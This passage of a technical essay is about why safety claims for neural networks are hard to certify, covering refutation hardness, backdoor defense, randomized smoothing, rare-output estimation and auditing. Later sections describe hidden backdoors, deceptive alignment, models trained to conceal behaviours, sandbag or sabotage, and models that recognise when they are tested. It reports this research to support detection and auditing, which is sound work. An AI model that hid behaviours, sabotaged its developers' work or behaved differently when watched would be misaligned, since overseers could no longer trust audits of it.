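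The traffic sign networks might be the best place to look for refutation hardness, because their binary units behave somewhat like logical constraints. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about them, but the winning tool found counterexamples to 36. At most nine of the claims could therefore be true, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

A more informative experiment would train networks of increasing width in the same way, collect claims known to be true, and measure how the number of splits grows. Exponential growth under several unrelated methods would give reason to suspect refutation hardness. Nobody can run this test on language models yet, because the bounds become useless long before the number of splits matters.

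## Where the comparison with random formulas fails

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the main reason to expect refutation hardness in trained networks is their resemblance to random formulas. The two differ in at least five ways:

| | Random 3-SAT formula | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Why the claim is true | too many clauses for any assignment to survive | possibly the way the network works |
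| Origin | a known random process | training on data |
| Maker | nobody with an interest in the result | a developer, perhaps a dishonest one |
| Size | grows without limit in the theorems | fixed |
| What sets the difficulty | clauses per variable | no agreed quantity |

Some of these differences make an audit look easier than refutation, and others make it look harder.

### True by count or true for a reason

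A random formula with many clauses almost surely has no solution, because each assignment is so unlikely to satisfy them all. Nothing more specific explains it, so perhaps there is no short proof that the formula has no solution. A trained network, however, may avoid an output because of how it works, and Gross and colleagues showed that knowing how a small transformer works can make a proof about it much shorter.

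The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which Eric Neyman wrote in 2025, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. (The center is a research group that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.)

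The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. Each gate is reversible, so different inputs give different outputs. A random circuit has, for example, n² layers of n gates. Each gate reads three randomly assigned wires and applies one of the 40,320 permutations of the eight settings of three bits. The circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

Hardly any random circuit should have this property. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 inputs to do this. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, the probability of finding none would be about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. Yet some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that negates every bit turns the ten final zeros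 into ones.

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that a polynomial-time verifier exists that reads a circuit and a string of advice, and for which

- every circuit with property P has some advice of polynomial length that the verifier accepts
- 99% of random circuits have no advice that it accepts.

The advice plays the part of the reason. The demands on the verifier are nearly the reverse of those on a refutation algorithm:

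| | Refuting random 3-SAT | No-coincidence conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Random instances with the property | almost all | almost none |
| Must succeed on | most random instances | every instance with the property |
| Wrong acceptances | none | allowed, for up to 1% of random circuits |

Advice that the verifier accepts therefore doesn't prove that a circuit has property P. A circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n has, by chance, about one bad input on average, so it has the property with a probability of about 37%. The verifier must accept all the circuits of this kind that have the property. The Alignment Research Center expects that pointing out the untouched bits will have to be enough for acceptance, in which case the verifier also accepts the 63% that lack it. An auditor would then learn that the circuit has a structure that could explain the property,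 but not whether it has the property.

With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The proof turns any formula into a circuit on three blocks of n bits. The circuit changes nothing if the first block satisfies the formula, and otherwise flips every bit of the third block, so it has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. With 99%, the verifier would still accept some advice for every unsatisfiable formula, but it might also accept advice for satisfiable ones, because these circuits are far from random. So the conjecture could be true even if random 3-SAT formulas have no short certificates.

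### Which kind of claim an audit makes

The conjecture suggests a rough test for audit claims, based on estimating how many bad inputs chance alone would produce. If the estimate is large but the network has no bad inputs, it probably has some structure that prevents them. If the estimate is far below one, the absence of bad inputs needs no explanation, and the claim resembles the unsatisfiability of a random formula.

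Both kinds of claim are easy to construct for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. One is the claim that no prompt of 20 tokens makes the model print a particular random string of 200 tokens. There are only $10^{100}$ such prompts but $10^{1000}$ strings of 200 tokens, so the claim is almost certainly true, and there may be no proof much shorter than trying every prompt. The other is the claim that no prompt of 20 tokens produces instructions for a weapon. If one prompt in $10^{50}$ would do so by chance, we would expect $10^{50}$ bad prompts, so if there are none, something in the model must be preventing them.

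Most claims that people want to audit seem to be of the second kind, which is the best argument against the comparison with random formulas. But the test requires a model of what would happen by chance, and nobody has a good one for a trained network. An auditor might also care about some claims of the first kind. For example, the claim that a random network of squaring units stays below 1.7 is true by sheer count and probably impossible to certify efficiently.

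### Attempts to test the conjecture

The Alignment Research Center rejected two earlier versions. The first concerned ordinary circuits with a single output bit that is always 1. Deep random circuits often compute a constant, so this property is unsurprising, and a verifier could do well by trying a few random inputs. The second concerned circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Sampling no longer helped, but many random circuits still computed constants. The present version uses reversible circuits, which avoid both problems as far as anyone knows, though a clever form of sampling might still make it trivial.

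A disproof of the conjecture would be very hard to find. The essay *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* points out that a disproof would also prove P ≠ NP, because if NP equaled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics either, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has property P by luck.

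According to the same essay, the 99% can be tightened under an extra assumption about translations between problems. A verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits without property P then yields one that wrongly accepts any smaller fixed share, although the running time may grow very quickly as the share shrinks. This makes the conjecture stronger than it looks, and the essay leans toward the view that it is false.

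Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the reversible circuits with random neural networks. The rare property is that no input from a given set makes every output negative. For this property to be a real coincidence, the network's outputs on different inputs must be nearly independent. They show, using an approximation for wide networks, that deep networks meet this condition exactly when each unit's activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on Gaussian inputs.

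Ordinary ReLU units fail this condition. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two inputs at one layer rises to about 0.61 at the next and 0.68 at the one after. If we subtract a constant of about 0.4 from each unit's output, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36. For most such activation functions, the width must also grow exponentially with the depth. Dunbar and Aaronson show only that these untrained networks are a suitable test case for the conjecture, and don't prove that it holds for them.

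Even if a reason exists, it still has to be found. *Competing with sampling*, which describes the Alignment Research Center's work in 2025, proposes an "explaining" algorithm that would run alongside training and build up an explanation of the network at each step, in about the time that training takes. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* likewise describes a technology that would record the algorithms inside a model as it is trained. Such a method would supply the argument that ordinary training leaves out, though the explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people.

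The group wants to use such explanations to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does. It has an algorithm of this type for estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula. But such an estimate doesn't refute the formula, because it could easily be zero even if one assignment satisfies the formula.

### Learning and refuting random labels

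A random formula comes from independent draws, while training selects weights that fit labeled examples. This kind of selection has a proven link to refutation. Write h(w, x) for the label that a network with weights w gives to an example x. A set of labeled examples is then a system of equations in the unknown weights:

$$h(w, x_1) = b_1, \quad h(w, x_2) = b_2, \quad \ldots, \quad h(w, x_m) = b_m.$$

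Learning means predicting the label of a new example when some w fits the system, while refuting means showing that no w fits it. For example, if h computes the parity of the bits of x that w selects, the system consists of XOR equations.

Vadhan (2017), in *On Learning versus Refutation*, proved that learning and refutation are equivalent up to polynomial factors. A class of functions is efficiently learnable, for all weights and all distributions of examples, exactly when an efficient algorithm can refute such systems with coin flips as labels, even if an adversary chooses the examples, as in semirandom refutation. Vadhan's refuter may be randomized and err with a small probability on any system, so a single run isn't a certificate in the strict sense.

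Suppose a learner needs 1,000 examples to predict a new label correctly at least two thirds of the time. To refute a system of 10,000 equations, we draw 1,001 of them at random, with repeats allowed. We show the learner the first 1,000 with their labels and ask for the label of the last. If some w fits the system, the learner is wrong at most a third of the time. If the labels are coin flips, the learner can only guess unless the last example was among the first 1,000, which happens at most a tenth of the time, so overall it is wrong at least 40% of the time. Repeating the test with more equations distinguishes an error rate of 33% from one of 40%.

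In the other direction, we build a learner from a refuter. Suppose the refuter uses 1,000 equations. It behaves differently on real labels than on coin flips, so if we replace the real labels with coin flips one at a time, its behavior must change at some point. The learner uses this change to predict an unknown label. It places the label's equation at a random position among the 1,000, with real labels before it and coin flips after it. It then guesses the label, runs the refuter, and reverses the guess if the refuter outputs that no w fits. The resulting prediction is right about 50.017% of the time. Boosting, a standard technique, combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one.

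Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz developed the first direction in 2014 to show that learning can be hard. Two years later, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz applied it to DNF formulas, which use "and" to join literals into groups and "or" to join the groups. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF formulas if, for every power $n^c$, there is a k such that no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random k-SAT with $n^c$ clauses. This assumption extends Feige's hypothesis. According to Vadhan, this route can't prove a lower bound anywhere near the running time of the best known algorithm, which is exponential in about $n^{1/3}$.

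Real labels contain mistakes, so Kothari and Livni (2017), in *Agnostic Learning by Refuting*, studied learners that only have to do about as well as the best function in the class. They define refutation complexity as the number of examples an efficient test needs to distinguish labels that correlate with some function in the class from random labels. Up to polynomial factors, this equals the number of examples an efficient learner needs. Their theorem applies to one distribution of examples at a time, while Vadhan's requires success on all distributions. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* gives a version of Vadhan's equivalence for imperfect labels and strong refutation.

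Researchers still use the connection between refutation and learning. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) uses refutation as an intermediate step in proving limits on learning algorithms that also test their assumptions about the data. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira survey many results in which a learner can be built from an algorithm that only distinguishes structured objects from random ones.

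### What learnability implies about one network

Networks may be hard to audit even though training works so well. The refutations in these theorems show that no weights w fit a given set of labels, whereas an audit has to show that no input x makes a network with given weights produce a bad output. Success on one data set also does not establish learnability in Vadhan's sense. As Goldberg and colleagues note, learning all circuits of polynomial size is infeasible under standard cryptographic conjectures, so practical training must rely on something special about real data.

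A class of functions can even be easy to learn and still contain functions that are hard to audit. For example, a 3-SAT formula can be treated as a function that outputs "true" on the assignments that satisfy it. A simple learner starts with every possible clause of three literals and deletes each clause that an example labeled "true" violates. It never deletes a clause of the hidden formula, and after polynomially many examples it will, with high probability, be wrong on only a small share of inputs. But certifying that a formula in this class never outputs "true" is the same problem as refuting it.

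The same learner also illustrates the best argument on the other side. Suppose the hidden formula is random, with ten clauses per variable, and the examples are random assignments. The learner almost surely sees no example labeled "true", so it deletes nothing. Its formula still contains all eight clauses on any three variables, which together prove that the formula never outputs "true". The hidden formula fits the same data but may have no short proof that it never outputs "true". Training could likewise favor networks that are easy to certify over others that fit equally well, but this depends on the training method, and learnability alone doesn't guarantee it.

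### A dishonest trainer

Random formulas may be too easy a comparison if the developer wants to hide something, because a dishonest developer can choose the network to suit. Quiet planting hides solutions in random problems. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the corresponding question for functions with a game between an attacker and a defender:

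1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which.

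The defender sees the complete description of the function. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the original and altered functions, and no defender could tell which was which.

With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can almost always win depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions from the class can label in every possible way. The defender can do so if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension, but not otherwise. The defender learns many new functions, each from a different small sample of the given function's outputs, and takes their majority vote on the suspicious input. Most of the samples contain no altered output, so most of the new functions behave like the original. A backdoor that changes fewer outputs is therefore easier to catch in this game.

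The same strategy runs in polynomial time if the class is efficiently learnable. Defense can also be easier than learning, for example with decision trees, which ask about one input bit at a time until they reach an answer, called a leaf. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in $10^{18}$. A random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep, so a random trigger almost certainly reaches a shallower leaf in the original tree. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, one in each tree. These inputs are rare enough only if the depths of the two leaves add up to at least 60, so the trigger's leaf in the altered tree must be more than 30 questions deep. The defender therefore only has to check the depth of the leaf that an input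 reaches.

Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin flip for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. All these results concern a defender who receives the suspicious input. An auditor who must approve a network before its release has no such input. Under cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide behavior so that no efficient method detects it, even with full access to the weights.

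*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from 2026, proves the stronger result that, for a large class of networks, the altered and honest versions are statistically close, so even someone with unlimited computing power can't reliably tell them apart by examining their weights. The flaw is that some very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the dishonest trainer can find such inputs in polynomial time.

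If altered and honest networks are statistically alike, most honest ones have the flaw too. Suppose that every altered network has it and that the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two kinds. Then at least 99% of honest networks have the flaw, so no sound certificate of its absence can exist for them. In quiet planting, by contrast, ordinary instances have no solution, and the only difficulty is certifying that. An auditor who faces a statistically hidden flaw would do better to ask for a different kind of network than to look for a better proof method.

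Christiano and colleagues are also interested in networks that acquire hidden behavior without a dishonest trainer. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves cooperatively only when it finds signs that it is in training. The trigger then need not be random, and a defense that retrains the model may reproduce the problem, because training caused it. Checks on how a function reaches its answer, such as the depth of a leaf, may carry over better, but they are hard to design. In one of their examples, a formula has a backdoor even though every gate receives each possible combination of input values on at least an eighth of random inputs to the formula, so no gate receives an unusual combination when the trigger arrives.

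An auditor may have access to the training process, an advantage that the game leaves out. Christiano and colleagues note that in their hard example for circuits, the defender could easily detect the trigger if it knew a secret from the function's construction. They suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about where the function came from.

### One network of fixed size

Feige's hypothesis and the spectral threshold describe what happens as the number of variables grows without limit, but an auditor has one network. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) explains why hardness is difficult even to define for small fixed objects. Adding a lookup table to a proof system can make all true statements up to a certain size easy to prove. Similarly, if a claim about a particular network is true, a program that always prints "the claim holds" is correct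 and fast for that network.

We can avoid this by fixing the method in advance. A given formula has a shortest resolution refutation of a definite length, and a given verifier needs a definite number of splits on a given network. But each number describes only one method. To say that every method is slow, we have to place the network in a family of growing networks, and we can choose that family in many ways. The same network belongs to one family in which only the width grows and to another in which the number of inputs grows too. The exact method that Froese and colleagues analyzed is fast on the first family and slow on the second.

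For random formulas, density determines where each method starts to work. Nobody has found a quantity that does this for trained networks. Some candidates are:

- The number of units per input. More units make refutation easier in the encoding with one unit per clause, but they make verification harder in the ReluSplitter benchmark.
- The number of training examples per weight. This measures how tightly the data constrain the weights, so it belongs to the learning problem and not to the search for bad inputs.
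- The margin between the network's true maximum output and the limit that it must respect.

The margin seems the most promising. In the random network of squaring units, raising the limit from 1.7 to 2.1 makes the claim easy to prove. But for trained networks, the margin needed for a proof also depends on the proof method and on how the network was trained, and the true maximum is usually unknown. Unlike density, the margin is also something an auditor can increase, by accepting a higher limit.

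## Weaker guarantees when no certificate is available

If a claim stays unproved at every limit an auditor can accept, several weaker guarantees remain:

| Method | What it promises | Against whom | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | small changes to an input won't alter the answer, with a small chance of error | anyone who alters that input | the original answer may already be wrong |
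| Estimating rare outputs | an estimate of how often a bad output occurs | nobody, because the inputs are random | search may miss the bad inputs |
| Estimating from the weights | the same, without running the network | nobody | the weights may not behave like random ones |
| Removal without detection | answers that a hidden flaw hardly affects | a dishonest trainer who also picks the input | the correct answers may lack the required structure |
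| Investigation | a record of what skilled testers found | models like those the testers have caught before | the model may hide its behavior better |

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier M with a new one. To classify an input x, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in x, runs M on many noisy copies, and outputs the most common label. Suppose M gives the label y to a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, with p above 1/2. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Lecture 17*, give the radius within which the new classifier always outputs y, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019:

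$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The formula holds because moving x a short distance changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so for any M, the share labeled y can't change much. With more than two labels, *Position* (2025) gives the radius as $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$, where $p_1$ is a lower bound on the share of the most common label and $p_2$ an upper bound on the share of the runner-up.

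The auditor has to estimate p from a sample. Suppose σ is 0.25 and M gives the same label to all 10,000 noisy copies. Then p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.80. With 100,000 copies, all given the same label, the radius would be 0.95. For a small color photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.80 allows every value to change by up to 3.6/255.

The 0.1% chance of error comes entirely from the auditor's own noise. It doesn't depend on how the network was made, so the guarantee holds even for a dishonest supplier's network. *LipNeXt* (2026) considers even this error rate too high for security-critical uses, and says the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image.

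The network usually has to be trained on noisy inputs first. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier methods on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the radius limits the sum of the changes to all values. With noisy training, a method that uses uniform noise certifies 69.8% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. Without noisy training, it certifies about 10% at every radius, no better than guessing among ten categories. The paper's own method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing.

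Certified figures can understate robustness. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the share of inputs that withstood attack exceeded the certified share by up to 30 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because the share that withstood attack leaves out inputs the detector had already misclassified. The attacks were also designed for a different model, so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

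Smoothing does not protect against a backdoor that covers a whole region. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, 2024) point out that a dishonest trainer can corrupt the answers for all inputs near a chosen one. The vote is then nearly unanimous for the wrong label, and the certificate correctly guarantees that small changes to the input won't alter that label. Smoothing is also designed for classification, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), whereas a language model that writes free text has no short list of labels to vote on.

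### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate the probabilities of outputs too rare for random testing to find. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight distributions of random inputs, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. For each distribution, they chose 256 tokens that the model outputs with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

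Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more common and then reweights the results to correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely as before and produces the target token, it counts as 1/1,000 of a hit.

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling** favors input tokens that raise the target's score on average, treating each position separately.
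- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling** changes one token at a time in a random walk that favors inputs with a high target score.
- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition** records the model's last activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines every first part with every second. From 65,536 recordings, this would make 4.3 billion artificial ones.
- **Gaussian Logit Difference** fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

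Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. The first importance sampling method did better on smaller models and the second on larger ones, where Wu and Hilton think interactions between tokens matter more.

Importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the target, so it fails whenever search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can feasibly find an input for a given output, but treating the function as random gives that output a probability of about $2^{-256}$. Methods based on activations could therefore be useful for hidden behavior, even though they performed worse in this experiment.

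*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a method that divides a rare event into stages. If one case in ten passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. The method moves through activations instead of text, guided by a fitted model of which activations are typical. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that an auditor worried about catastrophic failures might prefer.

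These experiments cover single output tokens and inputs whose tokens are drawn independently. Even a perfect estimate would describe only random inputs. If one in a billion of the $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts produces a bad output, there are $10^{91}$ bad prompts for an attacker to look for.

### Estimates computed from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's plan to estimate a network's average output without sampling has worked for one class of networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied fully connected networks with independent random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time, calculating each unit's average activation, the correlations between units, and similar statistics for larger groups. For example, a ReLU unit whose weighted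 sum is a standard normal variable has an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4.

For a fixed depth and high enough precision, the algorithm provably needs about n times fewer steps than sampling in a network of width n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU units. At width 256, with the same amount of computation, the algorithm's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

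The algorithm's advantage over sampling was especially large for rare events. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. At such low probabilities, sampling with that budget gives worse estimates than always guessing zero.

The theorem bounds the error averaged over random choices of weights, so it is still not a certificate for a particular network, which may be an exception. Training or a dishonest supplier could make exceptions common. Suppose two signals inside a network are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a third is always their product. Any two of the three are independent, so an estimate based on averages and pairwise correlations gives a probability of 1/8 that all three are 1. The true probability is 1/4. Tracking correlations among three signals fixes this case, but a supplier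 could use products of more signals. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained or adversarial networks will require information about how the weights were chosen.

A certificate would also need far more precision. Refuting a formula with 100 variables by estimating its share of satisfying assignments would require a proven error below about $10^{-30}$ on that formula.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

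A buyer can sometimes make a hidden flaw in a model harmless without knowing whether the flaw exists. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a dishonest company. A fraudulent filing passes if the taxpayer makes a small, secret change, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". The authority can't detect the trick, but it can avoid relying on the model's answer to the exact filing submitted.

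For example, suppose a model should compute a linear function of whole numbers modulo 101. The correct function is 3x, which the buyer doesn't know, and the model is wrong only at x = 10. To find the correct answer there, the buyer picks a random number, say 25, and asks the model about 10 + 25 = 35 and 10 + 50 = 60. The model answers 4 and 79. For any linear function, the value at 10 is twice the first answer minus the second. This gives −71, or 30 modulo 101, which matches 3 × 10.

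Each question on its own is uniformly random, so the supplier can't aim the flaw at it. If the model is wrong on only one of the 101 inputs, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. The buyer can repeat the procedure and take the most common result. Vafa and colleagues describe the same method for polynomials of higher degree, where it needs more points on the line.

When the inputs are real numbers, the buyer has to extrapolate from points that tend to be far away, which magnifies errors. The basic theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers inputs spread uniformly over a known convex region, with correct answers close to a linear function. To guarantee the buyer an error of at most δ on an input with n numbers, the supplied model's error must be at most δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. With 1,000 numbers, the model must be 20,000 times as accurate as the answers the buyer gets. If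 the noise in the correct answers is harmless, a better version of the theorem magnifies errors by about $n^{0.9}$ instead of n.

Another theorem shows how to produce a whole clean model if the input bits are uniformly random and the correct answers depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree.

The buyer can check the supplied model's average accuracy on trusted examples, but usually has to assume that the correct answers have the required structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind works for every distribution of data. The result can also be wrong on some inputs, as an honestly trained model can, and the method guarantees only that the supplier has almost no influence over which ones. Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language has structure that would make such a method possible.

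### How audits of language models stand

For language models, developers rely mainly on investigation. To measure how well it works, researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior and ask auditors who don't know the behavior to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model secretly tried to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered this. An AI agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many runs.

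Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could make ten guesses about the behavior. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write many text fragments for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or change internal activations helped less, and one meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

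The investigator's success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing.

These rates can be used to estimate how much a clean audit should lower an auditor's suspicion. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and the audit never flags a model without one. If the audit catches 58% of models with hidden behaviors, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If it catches 22%, the chance is still 8%. Nobody knows which test models most resemble a real case, so choosing between the two catch rates requires judgment.

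Models that deliberately underperform on tests may be harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' answers alone were not enough to identify the underperformers.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. A human auditor with an AI agent had two hours to judge five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's summary exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among about 2,100 transcripts. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide from audits. They recommend that future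 tests include subtler sabotage, models that conceal their aims and models that recognize a test.

Models already often recognize when they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, judging by its internal activations, seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behavior so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. A deceptively aligned model could pass an audit no matter how many transcripts the audit produces.

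Outside reviewers have raised related doubts. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would catch a misaligned model. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on a later Anthropic report, the company's case for low risk partly assumes that models are unlikely to misbehave in secret.

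### A procedure for one claim

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to approve prescription renewals. Requests for any of 200 listed drugs have to go to a pharmacist, so the classifier must never approve them. A language model turns each written request into a vector of 30 numbers, and a small network scores the vector. The system approves the request if the score is above zero. The numbers below are invented, but the steps would apply to any classifier of this kind.

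1. **Narrow the claim.** A simple rule can send every request that contains a listed drug's name to the pharmacist, and this needs no proof about the network. Wu and Hilton make a similar point about unwanted single tokens, which are easy to filter out. The difficult cases are misspellings, slang and indirect descriptions, which no rule fully covers. The auditor collects ten such wordings for each drug and draws a box around their vectors. The exact claim is that the network gives no vector in any of the 200 boxes a score above zero.

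2. **Try a verifier.** Suppose it proves the claim for 190 boxes and runs out of time on ten. If it had found a counterexample, the developer might have had to retrain the network, and the auditor to start again.

3. **Compare the best attack with the best bound.** In the ten undecided boxes, the highest score an attack finds is −0.4, and the lowest upper bound that the verifier can prove for all ten is 0.9. The true maximum lies somewhere between them. The hospital could raise the approval threshold to 0.9, which would settle the claim, but pharmacists would then have to review many harmless requests. It could also send every request whose vector falls in one of the ten boxes to a pharmacist. Past requests show how much extra work each option would cause. Suppose the hospital rejects both.

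4. **Ask the developer for a proof.** The developer may be able to run a verifier for longer, or retrain the network so that its bounds are tighter. Either way, the auditor should ask for a proof that a separate program can check. A developer might instead offer a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed training procedure. Vafa and colleagues explain that this can rule out tampering with the procedure, but not the use of poisoned training data. It also doesn't show that the claim is true.

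5. **State the weaker guarantee.** For the ten boxes, the auditor can apply smoothing to the 100 known wordings, provided the hospital uses the smoothed network for them. With an error rate of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could be as high as 10%, so the auditor sets the rate at 0.001%, which keeps the total below 0.1%. For all other wordings, the auditor runs the system on 300,000 past requests for listed drugs that the rule in step 1 would have missed. If it approves none, the testing bound gives a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

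The auditor's statement to the hospital could then read:

> The system sends every request that names a listed drug to a pharmacist. For 190 of the 200 drugs, we have proved that the network refuses every vector in the box around ten known indirect wordings. For the other ten drugs, small changes to the vectors of the known wordings don't alter the refusal, with less than a 0.1% chance that any of these certificates is wrong. With 95% confidence, the system approves at most one in 100,000 other indirect requests like those of past patients. We can't give a limit for people who search for a wording that gets through.
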